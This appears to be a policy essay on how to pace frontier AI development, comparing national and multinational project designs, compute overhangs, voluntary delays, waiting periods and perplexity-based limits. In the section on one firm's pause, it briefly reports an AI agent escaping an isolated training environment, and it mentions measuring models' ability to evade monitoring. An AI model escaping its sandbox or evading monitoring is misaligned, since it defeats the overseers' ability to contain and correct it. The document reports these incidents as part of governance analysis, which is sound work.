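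Countries outside the project might have no legal obligation to stop building frontier AI, at least at first. Member countries would monitor them through surveillance and espionage, and might also keep different technical secrets in separate parts of the project so that anyone who left could take only some of those secrets. Brundage thinks the number and ability of outside developers would limit how long the project could slow down. His plan would therefore still depend on the project having a lead, though it could use that lead well.

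**MAGIC.** Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest of the three designs in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only organization in the world that could legally develop advanced AI. It would start with systems at about the level of GPT-4 and look for versions that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable; otherwise, it would stop and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs.

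The pace would thus depend on how the consortium judged the results of safety research. Everyone else would be banned from training runs above a threshold. The suggested threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. Cloud companies would block larger runs. States that refused to sign, or broke the rules after signing, would lose access to AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. These controls would take time to work, because a state that left could keep using the chips it already had.

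Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. Their starting point, GPT-4's level of capability, has since become harder to restore because companies now sell far more capable models. If a consortium went back to that level, everyone it had forbidden to build much better systems would still have the knowledge and chips to do so.

Other proposals would assign building and inspection to different bodies. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield's plan for a joint project that trains frontier models and a separate agency that checks what everyone else is doing. Only countries that made verifiable commitments could import large numbers of chips. This arrangement would give an honest project a better idea of how much time it had to slow down.

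*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments are unlikely to create a project that could control the pace of AI development. According to the paper, a pause combined with a merger of the leading labs would help safety, but the labs' chief executives would not agree to it. The politically realistic version is a new public laboratory two or three generations behind the frontier. This laboratory might be useful for other purposes, but it would add a developer without slowing the existing ones.

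### What if the rival agreed to wait?

A project could slow down without a lead if its rivals slowed down too. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls joint regulation with China the linchpin of the plan, because analysts in the scenario insist that China would continue if the United States slowed down alone. The two countries would let each other see all their AI research, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*.

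This plan relies on an agreement between states and doesn't require a merger. Merging might still make compliance easier to check, since inspectors would watch one project in each country instead of many firms. A project built around secrecy would make compliance harder to check, and a rival that can't tell whether the project has slowed down has no reason to slow down in return.

Such agreements have drawbacks even for states that comply with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that its draft treaty would mean giving up America's technological lead and that inspections could expose sensitive information. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States could no longer rely on its lead for extra time.

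### What happens when the project speeds up again?

An overhang is unused capacity, such as idle chips or untried methods, that allows a sudden advance once a limit is lifted. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban. When it ended, developers could immediately train far larger models, and capabilities might rise extremely fast, or jump, until they returned to their old trend. If the available computing power grew 2.5-fold each year, roughly its recent rate, the first training run after the ban could be almost 100 times larger than the last one before it.

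A single project could deliberately create an overhang. Suppose its number of chips normally grows 2.5-fold each year and better methods triple the value of each operation, so its effective compute grows 7.5-fold. If the project then trains no stronger model for a year, the size of the jump when it resumes depends on what it kept doing during the pause.

| What continued during the year | Increase in effective compute | Largest jump on resuming |
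| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying chips and improving methods | 7.5 times | 12 months of progress |
| Improving methods only | 3 times | 6.5 months |
| Buying chips only | 2.5 times | 5.5 months |
| Neither | None | None |

In the first case, the pause does not delay the stronger model, because the project returns to its old trend in a single jump. The project still gains a year to study the weaker model. Whether that year is worth the jump depends on how much of what the staff learned still applies afterward.

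The project might not catch up immediately. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a lab that stopped training larger models would later return to its old trend or resume its old rate of progress from a lower level. If engineers learn things from each large run that they need for the next one, having more chips won't let them skip the missing runs. The jump would then be smaller than the table suggests. AI Impacts also asks whether the limit would end suddenly or gradually. A single project could decide that for itself unless a rival forced the decision.

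A pause might also slow the growth in chips, because manufacturers could invest less if the most advanced developers stopped buying. But many AI chips run existing models for customers, and that demand would continue during a pause on training new ones. A worldwide ban on training would probably slow hardware progress somewhat without stopping it.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* found no clear historical cases. Its discussion considers the limits on navies between the world wars. Figures for total tonnage seem to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. Even the American case is hard to interpret, because a country entering a world war would have built many ships anyway.

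Some objections to pauses go further than this evidence supports. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful from the claim that it only makes a pause less helpful. A year's delay followed by a six-month jump could still be better than no delay if the developers used the year well.

The most worrying kind of overhang may come from AI research. In the 2021 chats, Christiano told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, were unwilling or unable to use it to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. This is a concession, since his usual argument assumes that developers start using AI to do research while it is still mediocre at it.

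Suppose a project bans AI from its research for two years, and during that time its models become good enough to make research ten times as fast. When the ban ends, research immediately becomes ten times as fast. If the next model takes three months to build, it could contain 30 months of progress at the old pace. If the project had instead phased AI in over those two years, research would have sped up by about a third each quarter, and the staff could have adjusted their testing and trained models more often along the way.

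A single project is more likely than competing firms to build up a large unused ability by banning the use of AIs as researchers. A competing firm that imposed such a ban would soon fall behind one that used them, so the unused ability could not build up across the whole industry. A single project could keep the ban in place for years. Its caution would then make takeoff more discontinuous, unless it also planned how to end the ban.

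Brundage's plan includes a milder form of overhang. He expects progress to accelerate when the project moves from safety research to capabilities, partly because the project could reassign the chips that had been running automated safety researchers. If that raised the share of chips in the largest training run from a fifth to three-fifths, the run would be three times as big. At the growth rates in the table, this equals about six and a half months of progress.

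Safety research can also produce an overhang of ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that the consortium, in trying to make models easier to understand, might invent ways to get today's abilities from much smaller ones. If those methods leaked, others could use them to make the largest models far more capable. The consortium would therefore have to check its research carefully before sharing it, even with its own member states.

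An overhang also makes a pause less stable. If two countries stop for a year while their chips and ideas accumulate, each knows that the other could jump ahead as soon as it broke the agreement. The longer they wait, the larger that jump becomes, and the more dangerous it is to be the second to resume.

### How could a project keep the restart small?

One remedy is to resume in small, scheduled steps. For example, the project that paused for a year while its chips and methods kept improving could limit itself to doubling its effective compute once every two months. Each step would bring about four months of progress at its earlier rate, instead of 12 in a single jump. The project would return to its old trend in about eleven months, progressing roughly twice as fast as usual until then. Testing would have to keep up with this pace, and the project would need a large enough lead to allow for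 the extra months.

A schedule based only on chips could miss a large improvement in methods. If somebody discovered a technique that tripled the value of each operation, a training run of the permitted size could still produce a big jump. Brundage's milestones would therefore respond to increases in either compute or measured ability. But the project can't measure a model's abilities until the model is at least partly trained, so it would also need to check models during training and be willing to stop partway. Similarly, the project could let AI do a slightly larger share of AI research each month, instead of banning it and then allowing it without limit.

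Limits on chips act earlier, by preventing part of the overhang from forming. In the example, a project that stopped adding chips during its pause would cut the largest possible jump from 12 months to six and a half. A government can repeal a ban on training overnight, but a limit on chips is harder to reverse quickly because factories need time to make more.

A project that limited its chips would lose some of the benefits of waiting, because chips are also useful for safety research and for running existing models. A limit that covered only the project would also help its rivals, who could buy the chips it turned down. Limiting chips therefore suits an international agreement better than a national project in a close race. It would not stop improvements in methods, which need far fewer people and much less equipment than a chip factory and are much harder for inspectors to detect.

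The project could reduce visible jumps by releasing weaker versions of its best model first, then stronger ones as hospitals, banks and governments adapted. Brundage lists several levels of access, from limited remote use of the strongest model, through weaker models run in secure data centers in other countries, to models that anyone can download. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the law could confine a central project to the main stage of training and to safety testing, and require it to share models close to the frontier with several private companies. Competition among those companies would restore some of the commercial pressure for frequent releases.

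Gradual releases would not protect the project's own safety staff, who would still face the full jump inside the laboratory. Releases also help foreign rivals, so a project that released models close to its best would lose part of the lead that was supposed to let it go slowly. As a compromise, the project could hold back its most recent few months of progress, so that outsiders would still see regular, moderate steps but rivals would have less to copy.

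## Could competing firms be slowed down without merging them?

Competing firms could slow down together without merging. This might preserve the small steps that competition tends to produce while easing the pressure to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed slowdowns of this kind on November 30, 2026, so comparing a single project only with an unrestrained race is no longer enough.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

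In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced several voluntary steps at the company. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

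Amodei delayed the training run by six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. In a passage StanislavKrym posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

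Even a sincere delay may achieve little if research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use the improvements in January. On this estimate, continued research makes up for about 94% of the lost time. The January run might also be a slightly larger step than a November run would have been, since it can include six more weeks of research.

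### Why does one firm's delay change the frontier so little?

Rivals weaken the effect further. If the leading firm is *L* weeks ahead and stops for *D* weeks, it delays the frontier by at most the smaller of *L* and *D*, because the next firm reaches the leader's level after *L* weeks and then passes it.

| Leader's advantage over the next developer | Most that a six-week stop delays the frontier | Most that a six-month stop delays it |
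| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not at all | Not at all |
| 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2 months | 6 weeks | 2 months |
| 12 months | 6 weeks | 6 months |

Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October, so neither could have delayed the frontier much then by stopping alone. A merged project with a 12-month lead could delay it without any other developer's agreement.

One firm's pause can even make progress less smooth. If three equally good firms take turns releasing models, a new one comes out every two months, and one firm drops out, the frontier moves just as fast on average, but its steps alternate between two and four months of progress.

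A firm that pauses still loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI said it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now wants shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind.

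Amodei thinks one firm's safety practices can spread to others without such rules. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If OpenAI and Google copied the training delay, the delay would matter more than it appears to in the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that practices spread this way, but objects that Anthropic's race to build stronger models encourages others to race too.

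### Would a waiting period slow progress or shrink the steps?

A short wait that applies to every model may slow progress more than one longer delay. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it. Lifland expects that to postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and he stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

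A simple model helps explain why the delay grows. Suppose AI does all the research, and progress is proportional to the ability of the model doing it. Without a wait, ability grows at a rate *r*. With a wait of length *w*, the model doing the research is always *w* out of date, so the growth rate falls to *g*, where

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gw*)

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
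| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 3.9 months | 5.1 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.2 months |
| 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 6–7 weeks |

A fixed wait has little effect when models improve slowly but slows progress a lot when they improve quickly. It is therefore well suited to an intelligence explosion, when many people most want extra time.

A 75-day wait before labs use new models for research would do much less to limit the size of each step than to slow progress. A lab could finish a slightly better model every week and start using each one 75 days later, so its progress would be slower but just as smooth. It could also build one enormously better model and wait 75 days. Its safety staff would have time to study the model before it helped build a successor, but the jump would be just as large.

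Amodei would apply the wait to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Depending on how regulators interpreted that phrase, a firm might avoid the wait by making many modest improvements. The steps would at least be small, but progress would not slow as intended. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with one that had already completed the wait, rather than with the model just before it.

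The wait also doesn't necessarily increase visible jumps, because it restricts research, not sales. A firm could sell a model to the public before its own researchers used it to build the next one. Anthropic's pause on general release tends to increase visible jumps, because the company may improve its models for months before most people can use them. Rivals' releases and published test results limit how much of that progress stays hidden.

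### What is perplexity, and can it measure a safe limit?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want competition to continue, which they say gives people choice and prevents a concentration of power.

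The yardstick they suggest comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's scores on November 22 and urged developers to adopt the measure for shared safety standards. A language model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then

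perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as picking at random from ten options. If the probability improves to one in eight, perplexity falls to 8, so lower scores are better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute, which many older proposals used, because perplexity also reflects better pretraining methods. A firm that gets twice as much from each chip would reach a perplexity limit sooner, but could stay below a compute limit. Publishing the scores also makes the jumps that outsiders see smaller. Pachocki's figures included an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, so outsiders learned of an improvement before they could use it.

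A perplexity limit could miss a lot of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Perplexity then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A limit set near GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Some of this pattern may be measurement error, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer and tested on only a small amount of text.

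Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this his first objection when he replied for Anthropic on December 4. He is the company's chief science officer, and he published Anthropic's own loss curve in return for OpenAI's. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the comparisons he drew from Anthropic's internal capability scores:

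| OpenAI model | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 127 | Nearly the same as o1's |
| o1 | 142.5 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o's |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3's |
| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5's |

A minimum permitted loss, lowered over time, would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's scale. If that scale matches Epoch's, on which the frontier has risen by 16.6 points a year, the difference equals about 16 months of progress. A firm could make a jump of that size without approaching the limit.

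Kaplan's second objection is that a firm could worsen its model's score with almost no loss of capability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be highly capable. Kaplan also worries that the limit would push firms toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic found evidence that flawed training environments had contributed to some recent incidents.

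Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws aimed at pretraining might miss progress as companies turned to models that reason for longer before answering. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so regulators who had dropped it from their rules would have missed that progress instead.

### How much would a perplexity limit slow AI?

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when perplexity stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the perplexity of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of the usual progress would remain if perplexity stayed the same (95% confidence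 interval 35% to 75%).

If closed models behave the same way, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure they do. Firms might also put more money into reinforcement learning once they could no longer improve pretraining, which would make the remaining progress faster than in his data.

Slower progress would usually mean smaller steps if firms released models on the same schedule. But the limit could not guarantee smaller steps, because nobody knows how much ability a given improvement in perplexity brings. In response to OpenAI's chart, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists a related difficulty that Pachocki himself raised. Even a perfect predictor could not be certain of every next word, and nobody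 knows how low perplexity can go. The last few hundredths of reduction in perplexity might bring little, or might bring abilities that no earlier model had.

The limit could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it is raised, because a developer could then use all the training methods it had collected in the meantime. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that labs would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and Pachocki expects a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027. Raising the limit in small increments would make the jump smaller, at least for pretraining.

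Making firms wait at the same limit would also narrow the gaps between them. If OpenAI reached the limit first and Google was six weeks behind, Google would catch up while OpenAI waited. No firm would have a long lead when the limit rose. That would make it harder for one developer to surprise the others with a large advance, though it might also make them hurry more once they could proceed.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be useful but weaker than other ways of pacing AI. They think it would be harder to evade than a company's promise to pause until it has written a convincing argument that its model is safe, because perplexity is a number.

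### What would a binding agreement need?

A slowdown would probably need to be based on more than one measure. Besides pretraining loss, Kaplan wants to measure the finished model's ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring the finished model's ability would catch a system like o3. Measuring the research speedup could warn that progress was about to accelerate, before any single model looked dangerous.

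Lifland favours a cap on the compute that firms use for AI research and development. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, cutting that compute to a quarter would halve the speed. A monthly cap that included training runs would also prevent a firm from saving its chips for one huge run. This would limit jumps in capability from scale, but it could not stop a jump from a much better method.

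The parties would then need a way to check one another. OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would do the checking or what would happen to a firm that broke the rules. Amodei wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes what evaluators might monitor: how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

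Rivalry between firms makes public checking difficult. Anthropic said it redacted METR's October assessment to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Evaluators could therefore probably report whether a firm had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing its methods, but other firms would have to trust the evaluators. A merged project would have no domestic rivals to keep secrets from, although a government might hide the same facts for security reasons.

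Perplexity would be easier to check than most alternatives if evaluators could run each firm's pretrained model on the same secret, recent text. Ivanov adjusted his scores for differences in how models divide text into tokens, and got similar results for web pages, code and other material. Anyone can download the models he studied, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to give evaluators access to their pretrained models.

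American antitrust law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements among rivals that limit competition. A private deal to delay better products could expose the firms to lawsuits, even if they made it for safety. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt individually, which should carry less legal risk than a joint promise. But a firm that sets its own limit can abandon it when a rival pulls ahead.

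A law that imposed the same limit on every firm would avoid the antitrust problem, since the firms would be obeying the government and not a private agreement. Congress could also exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already allows the government to approve some voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. It is less clear whether the act could cover a general slowdown in AI. The director of a merged project could delay a model without an agreement with a competitor.

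Any agreement must also include every developer near the frontier. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down but Google did not, they could delay the frontier by only about five or six weeks, judging by Google's position in October. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so all the American firms together could delay the frontier by at most about that long unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

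Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that this is enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as limits on chip exports. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants an international agreement. A merged project might have a somewhat longer lead because it could pool chips, but it too would need China's cooperation to delay for many years.

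### One shared pretraining project

A government could also merge only part of AI development. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that would do the pretraining and safety testing, while competing companies would adapt and sell its models.

The project would control how much each new pretrained model improved on the last, while the companies would still compete in the later stages of training. Suppose the frontier normally rises by 16 points a year, half from pretraining and half from everything else, which is roughly the split Ivanov found. If the project shared one new model a year, the companies would raise the frontier gradually by eight points, and the new model would add another eight at once, equal to six months' progress. With four new models a year, each would add two points, or six weeks' progress. The first shared model might be a much larger step, because the project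 would have the companies' combined chips.

This arrangement would make a limit on perplexity easier to apply, because evaluators would have only one set of pretrained models to measure and would not have to compare different companies' methods. But the project could not control the pace of all AI progress. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that companies could still make large advances after pretraining, in the stage that Kaplan considers riskier. The government would therefore need separate tests for the finished products.

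The companies would compete to sell each model's new abilities, so outsiders would probably see them soon after the companies received the model. But every company would receive the same model on the same day, so releases would be less staggered and would smooth progress less. Several companies' products might improve at once after months of smaller changes, making the visible jump larger even if nobody kept the model secret for long. The project could avoid this by sharing new models often.

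### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different compromise in a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Private companies would build AGI under rules set by their home governments, and investors from around the world could buy shares in them. The model allows for one AGI company or several, and would combine financial interests in AGI more than the work of building it.

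A single company would affect the frontier much as a national project would. It could pool chips, skip intermediate models and set its own pace without fear of a domestic rival. But its shareholders would give it a stronger reason to sell intermediate models than a project with a guaranteed state budget would have. It would also have to tell investors something about its progress, which might make the jumps outsiders see smaller, though its financial reports would not have to describe what its best unreleased model can do.

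With several companies, as there are now, one firm's decision to skip a generation would matter less than a single project's. Shared ownership could also reduce the pressure to race. Suppose a fund owns 5% of each of two companies, and one takes $100 billion in value from the other by releasing a model first. The fund gains $5 billion on one holding and loses $5 billion on the other, so it has less reason to demand a hurried release than an investor who owns shares in only one of the companies. But this helps only if such funds have enough votes to influence the companies, and they would still profit if AI as a whole advanced faster.

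Foreign shareholders might have less reason to support a rival project, since they would receive part of the profits from this one. But dividends would do little to reassure a government that mainly feared American military power. Bostrom's model therefore makes it somewhat easier for companies to accept a slower pace, but a regulator would still have to set that pace and check that companies kept to it.
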